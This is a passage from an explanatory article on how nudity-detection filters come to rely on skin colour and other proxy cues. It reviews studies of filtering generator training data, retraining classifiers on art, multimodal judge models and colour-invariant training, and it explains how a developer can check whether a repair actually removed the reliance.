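| Explicit nude (b = 1) | 0.99, blocked | 0.92, blocked |
| Nude from the side (b = 0.25) | 0.82, blocked | 0.38, allowed |

Without skin hue, only the less explicit of the two nudes gets past the filter.

That changing an image's colours can easily fool trained filters has only been inferred from cases like the desert screensavers. The most direct test, by Alecci and colleagues, suggests otherwise, at least for explicit pictures. Three commercial services still flagged nearly all the pornographic images they had flagged before, even when the images no longer had natural skin colours.

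Trained filters can be fragile in ways that have little to do with skin hue. In *UnsafeBench*, deliberately changing pixel values by at most about 1% of their range reversed many of the open classifiers' correct decisions. Such changes are far too small to turn skin an unnatural colour. Random changes of the same size reversed at most about 6% of correct decisions.

The 1996 skin filter, by contrast, uses hand-written colour rules and always misses greyscale nudes. If the Metropolitan Police's software, which flagged deserts in 2017, used a similar rule, it would also have missed black-and-white nudes.

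## Before-and-after studies of filtering and repair

Developers can investigate what causes a filter's errors by altering the filter and seeing which mistakes disappear, or by filtering a generator's training pictures and seeing how its output changes.

### Filtering the training data of DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data of its 2022 image generator. OpenAI began with a few hundred labelled examples per category and improved its classifiers in rounds. To reduce false alarms, people labelled pictures that the current classifier flagged at a very strict setting. To reduce misses, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, found the forbidden pictures they tended to miss, and had people label similar ones.

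OpenAI then ran the classifiers over hundreds of millions of captioned images. It chose strict thresholds because adding a concept to a generator later is easier than removing one. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of which broke no rules.

To measure the side effects of filtering, the company trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on all the images and one on the filtered set. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on all the images produced more men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered set produced almost only men. Filtering also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man".

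Those cuts look too small to explain the CEO pictures. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. The filters may have removed a larger share of pictures of women in offices than of women overall, or the generator may have exaggerated a small imbalance.

To explain the skew, OpenAI suggested that the collection may show women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers may be biased. Word counts can't separate these explanations, because even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more pictures of women if more of them were sexual. The counts also combine the effects of the sexual and violence filters, and OpenAI published none for words about skin tone.

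The company corrected the skew by giving some of the remaining images more influence in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the full collection or the filtered one, and gave each image the weight

w = P(full | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the full collection counts 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, so that it would pick up broad categories and not simply copy the filter's rule. With the weights applied, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the full collection and "man" 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's post lists the two words in the wrong order here; The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* has them the right way round.)

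Reweighting left the filter unchanged, so its success doesn't show which cue caused the skew. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely. If the filter removed every photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, for example, there would be none left to give more weight.

For the next generator, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content. The card says, without giving figures, that this enlarged the training set and reduced the generator's bias against drawing women. The broad filters had evidently been removing many pictures of women that the narrower ones let through. Either reliance on exposed skin or a broad definition of "sexual" would explain this.

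### Changing a finished generator

Developers can also train an already trained generator further until it no longer produces nudity, which is called machine unlearning. Wei et al. (2024), in *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning*, found that some unlearning methods made existing biases up to six times as large. They traced the increase to the synthetic pictures used for the extra training. If most of the harmless replacement pictures showed men, for instance, the generator could learn to draw men more often as well as to avoid nudity. Wei et al. then used an automatic search to find a mix of training pictures that balanced safety against fairness.

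A skewed generator is therefore weak evidence that the nudity filter is skewed. Here the skew came from the replacement pictures and could have arisen even if a perfect classifier had chosen what to remove.

Steering a generator towards pictures that people like can add nudity. Abdel Magid and colleagues started from generated full-body pictures of women and men doing ordinary things, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. They kept the prompt the same and adjusted the generator's random starting noise over 100 steps to raise the score from a reward model, which rates how good a picture is. They then separately measured whether an NSFW classifier rated the picture as anything other than "neutral" and how much the skin exposure ratio rose.

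The largest increases came from PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between generated pictures. It raised the share of pictures rated NSFW by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

The second measurement matters because the NSFW classifier could be biased against women. If its ratings had risen while skin exposure stayed the same, bias would be a plausible explanation. Both rose, so the pictures probably became more revealing, and the published examples show people losing clothes during the process. But the poses also became more sexual, so we can't tell from these averages how much the extra skin contributed to the ratings. One could check this by looking only at pictures whose skin exposure hardly changed.

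Steering can also change who is in the picture. In a separate experiment with prompts about occupations, steering with two other reward models turned more than 80% of the pictures of Black people into pictures that a CLIP-based classifier labelled White. When this happens, a comparison of NSFW ratings by skin tone before and after steering would compare pictures of different people. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered measuring skin tone directly but found the estimates too sensitive to lighting.

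### Adding harmless pictures that contain the cue

The most direct way to stop a classifier from relying on a proxy is to train it on more harmless pictures that contain the proxy. Compton recommended this for the model that associated red lips and navels with pornography.

In the earlier invented example of 500 nude and 500 clothed photographs, a colour rule was right 90% of the time. Suppose the developer adds 400 skin-coloured but harmless pictures of dunes, swimmers and close-up faces. The rule now gets 900 of 1,400 pictures right, or 64%. Labelling every picture harmless would do equally well, so a classifier can now improve much more in training by using something better than colour.

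OpenAI used a version of this repair on the DALL·E 3 output filter, a small network on top of CLIP that detects "racy" images. The filter tended to miss images with only a small offensive area, so OpenAI took 100,000 harmless images and pasted a racy one over 20% of each. On their own, these images would have made the pasted rectangle a new proxy, because every image that had one was racy. OpenAI therefore made a second set in which the pasted image was harmless too.

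| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General test, racy images caught | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| General test, harmless images flagged | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| Images from an early trial, racy images caught | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 64 hard images, many with small offensive areas | 31 caught (48%) | 41 caught (64%) |

After the repair, the filter caught a third more of the hard images, but its result on the general test hardly changed, so that test alone would not have shown the improvement. Scoring three overlapping crops of each image and keeping the highest score raised the number caught to 50 of 64.

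This repair concerned the size of the offensive area, not colour, but the same method would suit a colour cue. The control would be just as important, because if a developer added only images of dunes, the classifier might learn that sand is safe and still flag planks.

The filter may also have learned errors from its labels. OpenAI first labelled each image by whether a text filter had flagged its prompt, then corrected the labels with a Microsoft service that scores raciness. The same service, or a related one, probably gave the picture of Mauro in a bra its 97% score. OpenAI checked 1,024 images by hand to choose a threshold for the service, but choosing a threshold would not remove a consistent bias in how the service scores lingerie.

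Later training can also undo a repair of this kind. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tested networks on small pictures overlaid with artificial textures. Breaking the link between texture and label reduced reliance on the texture more than degrading the pictures did, but later training on pictures in which the texture predicted the label again could reverse the benefit. A company that repaired its filter with pictures of dunes and then updated it on new pornography and office photographs might make the filter rely on the old cue again.

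### Fine-tuning on art

Tests on art show more clearly how a repair can raise accuracy and still fail. Riccio and colleagues counted every artistic nude as safe, so every work flagged as unsafe in their study is a false positive. They used the WikiArt nudes and 143 contemporary works, supplied by the campaign group Don't Delete Art, that social media platforms had censored.

| Classifier | WikiArt nudes flagged | Female nudes flagged | Male nudes flagged | Censored works flagged |
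|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.0% | 8.3% | 5.5% | 34.7% |
| OpenNSFW 2 | 35.8% | 35.0% | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| Private Detector | 7.4% | 7.7% | 4.5% | 21.5% |

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones. OpenNSFW 2 showed no such gap overall, but for works from 1800 to 1850 it flagged 55.7% of the male nudes and 45.5% of the female ones. Nearly everyone in these pictures is undressed, so the amount of bare skin probably explains less of the gender gap than it could in ordinary photographs, though visible breasts might explain some of it.

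Riccio and colleagues then trained the three classifiers further, using most of the WikiArt nudes as safe examples and most of the Reddit pornography as unsafe ones. They retrained only the last layer of NudeNet and OpenNSFW 2, which changes how a network weighs its existing features without adding new ones.

On pictures held back from the same two sources, all three classifiers rose above 95%. On the censored works, the results were much worse:

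| Classifier | Censored works passed before | Censored works passed after |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| OpenNSFW 2 | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Private Detector | 78.5% | 57.9% |

Riccio and colleagues conclude that the picture alone may not contain enough information to tell art from pornography. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers learned to tell paintings from photographs. Brushstrokes separate WikiArt from Reddit images very well, but two thirds of the censored works are photographs or photorealistic drawings. If so, the extra training taught the classifiers to use brushstrokes as a new proxy for safety.

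Private Detector's fall is probably also due to its becoming stricter, since it caught 74.5% of the held-out pornography before the extra training and over 95% afterwards.

As an alternative, the researchers used CLIP without further training. They wrote five phrases for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and five for art, such as "Nude Portraiture", and classified each picture by which phrases its embedding was closest to. This method passed 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, and caught 82.8% of the pornography. It did better than the original Private Detector on all three sets, which making the Private Detector more or less strict could not achieve. Compared with NudeNet, it passed more art but missed about four times as much pornography.

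The pornographic pictures that CLIP missed mostly showed women in refined poses and lighting, and none showed intercourse. Those pictures presumably had plenty of skin in ordinary colours, so the method seems to depend partly on whether a picture looks like art.

### Captions, body parts and written rules

Kim and colleagues repaired LAION's CLIP classifier by combining it with their keyword search of automatic captions. Accuracy rose from 0.982 to 0.987, and the overall F1 score rose from 0.974 to 0.980. The gain came from catching more nudes, with the share missed falling from 1.4% to 0.7%. The F1 score for normal pictures fell from 0.970 to 0.964.

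The rounded figures imply that, among 12,252 photographs, the combined filter missed about 67 nudes instead of about 134 and raised perhaps ten more false alarms. These results suggest that the filter blocks a picture whenever either check flags it. If so, the captions can't correct false alarms from LAION's classifier. A bikini photograph that the classifier wrongly flags stays flagged even if the caption says "a woman in a bikini". The combined filter is more accurate, but it still uses the proxy that caused that false alarm.

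Switching to body-part detection is a bigger change, and it should make a filter less likely to flag a picture for its overall colour. NudeNet's detector flagged very few harmless pictures in the tests by Liu and colleagues, but that could be due to its strict threshold as well as its focus on body parts. Testing the whole-picture NudeNet model on the same images, at a threshold where it missed as many nudes as the detector did, would help to separate the two effects.

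The written definition given to a vision-language model can specify that bare skin alone is not enough to flag an image. *LlavaGuard* (2024) gives an example in which the model accepts a picture of shirtless people because no genitals are visible. *SafeVision* (2025) also defines each category in detail and asks the model for a short reason with its verdict. The sample reason in its prompt template cites visible breasts and a heart-shaped tattoo, although the tattoo has no bearing on nudity.

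Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, found that models of this type used exposed skin as a proxy for nudity. If a person's upper body was bare, a model tended to say that the buttocks were unclothed too, even when they were fully covered. The researchers suggest that this happened because bare upper bodies and bare buttocks usually appeared together in the training images.

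Their repair starts by replacing vague rules such as "should not depict sexual images" with specific ones, and splitting these into simple conditions. For each condition, the model's answer becomes a score,

score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")).

The program then removes the region that the question is about and puts the question to the model again. Suppose a photograph shows a shirtless man in trousers, and the model scores "buttocks unclothed" at 0.85 for the whole picture and 0.80 with that region removed (these numbers are invented). The score barely depends on the region, so the program treats the answer as unreliable. If the man were naked and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.30, that would show that the score depended on the region. A second check compares the score with the model's answer when it receives no picture, to detect any general tendency to answer yes or no.

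The full method reached 94.8% accuracy with the largest model tested. That figure also covers rules about violence and injuries, so it doesn't show how often the mistake about buttocks still occurs. The repair leaves the association in the model. The model still gives the misleading answer, but the program detects it and compensates.

### Making colour unreliable during training

A developer who suspected that a nudity classifier used skin hue could recolour its training pictures at random, so that hue no longer predicted the label. The developer could also balance or alter the skin tones in the nude and harmless pictures to make the classifier treat skin tones alike. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested either repair on a nudity classifier. Kim and colleagues created portraits with a wide range of skin tones to train their cartoon generator, not the nudity filter.

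The closest test involved networks that mark which pixels in a photograph are skin. Xu, Sarkar and Abbott (2022), in *Color Invariant Skin Segmentation*, trained two such networks, U-Net and FCN, with and without recoloured copies of the training pictures. They rotated the hue in steps of 60 degrees, weakened the colours down to grey, and darkened the pictures. They measured the overlap between the marked area and the real skin as

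overlap = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area.

| Measure | U-Net before | U-Net after | FCN before | FCN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, normal colours | 95.59% | 96.33% | 95.78% | 95.89% |
| Overlap, normal colours | 80.76% | 83.44% | 79.63% | 81.60% |
| Overlap, greyscale | 0.55% | 69.42% | 47.13% | 77.20% |
| Overlap, 20 pictures with neon light or filters | 11.76% | 35.85% | 12.05% | 64.92% |

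Accuracy on normal photographs barely reflected how heavily U-Net depended on colour. Before the repair, its accuracy on them was almost 96%, yet it found practically no skin in greyscale photographs. After the repair, it found most of the skin in greyscale photographs, while its accuracy on normal ones rose by less than one percentage point.

The two networks had nearly the same accuracy at the start, but FCN depended on colour much less than U-Net. Only FCN had been pretrained on other images, which fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that networks trained from scratch are more sensitive to a loss of colour. The networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not be the whole reason.

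Reducing reliance on hue did not reliably reduce differences in performance between skin tones. U-Net's F1 score for the darkest of the six Fitzpatrick types rose from 84.7% to 86.1%, but its score for the second darkest fell from 92.0% to 89.4%. FCN's score for the darkest type fell slightly, and its scores became less even across the groups. Recolouring a photograph of a light-skinned person doesn't add the shadows, highlights and hair of someone with dark skin. A nudity classifier might need one repair to reduce its reliance on hue and another to reduce differences in performance between skin tones.

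Methods for reducing skin-tone bias do exist for classifiers that diagnose skin conditions. *CAMEO* (2026) replaces the skin around a lesion with synthetic skin of another tone and leaves the lesion untouched. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) weights training images by skin tone. Both methods could also work for image safety classifiers, since changing the tone of someone's skin doesn't change whether they are naked.

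Balancing real photographs would be harder, because it requires more nude pictures of dark-skinned people. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (Cintaqia et al., 2025) reviewed how researchers collect and use nude images and found few norms. Some researchers had published nude images with uncensored faces, and some had deliberately collected and shared abusive material. Altering the skin tone in photographs that people have agreed to share would avoid part of this problem, if their consent covers altered copies.

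### What a successful repair shows

If a developer adds 5,000 harmless pictures of dunes to the training set and the filter stops flagging dunes, the old filter evidently relied on something that dunes share with nudes. The repair alone doesn't show whether that was colour, smoothness or shape. To test for colour, the developer could train another copy of the filter with the same dunes recoloured blue. If that copy produced just as few false alarms on ordinary sand, hue was probably not the main cause.

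The extra pictures can also change the filter's strictness, because a classifier trained on more harmless pictures tends to give everything lower scores. The developer would need to compare the old and new filters at thresholds where they miss the same share of nudes. If the repair fails, the filter may still have been relying on the original cue, since 5,000 pictures may have been too few to correct it.

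Accuracy alone can be misleading even when it rises a good deal. In this invented example, a developer retrains a filter on more pornography and more office photographs, then tests it on 1,000 pictures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nudes missed | 50 of 500 | 20 of 500 |
| Ordinary harmless pictures flagged | 24 of 480 | 14 of 480 |
| Skin-coloured scenes flagged | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 91.4% | 95.2% |

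The filter makes about half as many mistakes as before, but it flags more skin-coloured scenes. These scenes make up only 2% of the test, so they hardly affect the total number of mistakes.

According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, researchers usually test a repair on pictures without the misleading cue, or shortcut, and only sometimes compare how much the model relies on it before and after the repair. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes that comparison with two sets of pictures, one showing only the object and the other only the shortcut. Some repairs changed the model's reliance on the shortcut weakly or inconsistently. One of these repairs sometimes made the model worse at using the shortcut, but often made it worse at recognising the object too.

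For skin hue, the equivalent sets would be greyscale nudes and colour pictures of sand or wood. After a successful repair, the filter would no longer flag the sand or wood but would still catch the greyscale nudes.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) measured this on UrbanCars, a set of test pictures with more than one misleading cue. Correcting for one cue noticeably increased another's influence in 11.8% of cases, though usually not by much. A developer who trains a nudity filter to ignore hue should therefore check whether it has begun to flag more women, more swimwear or more close-ups of faces.
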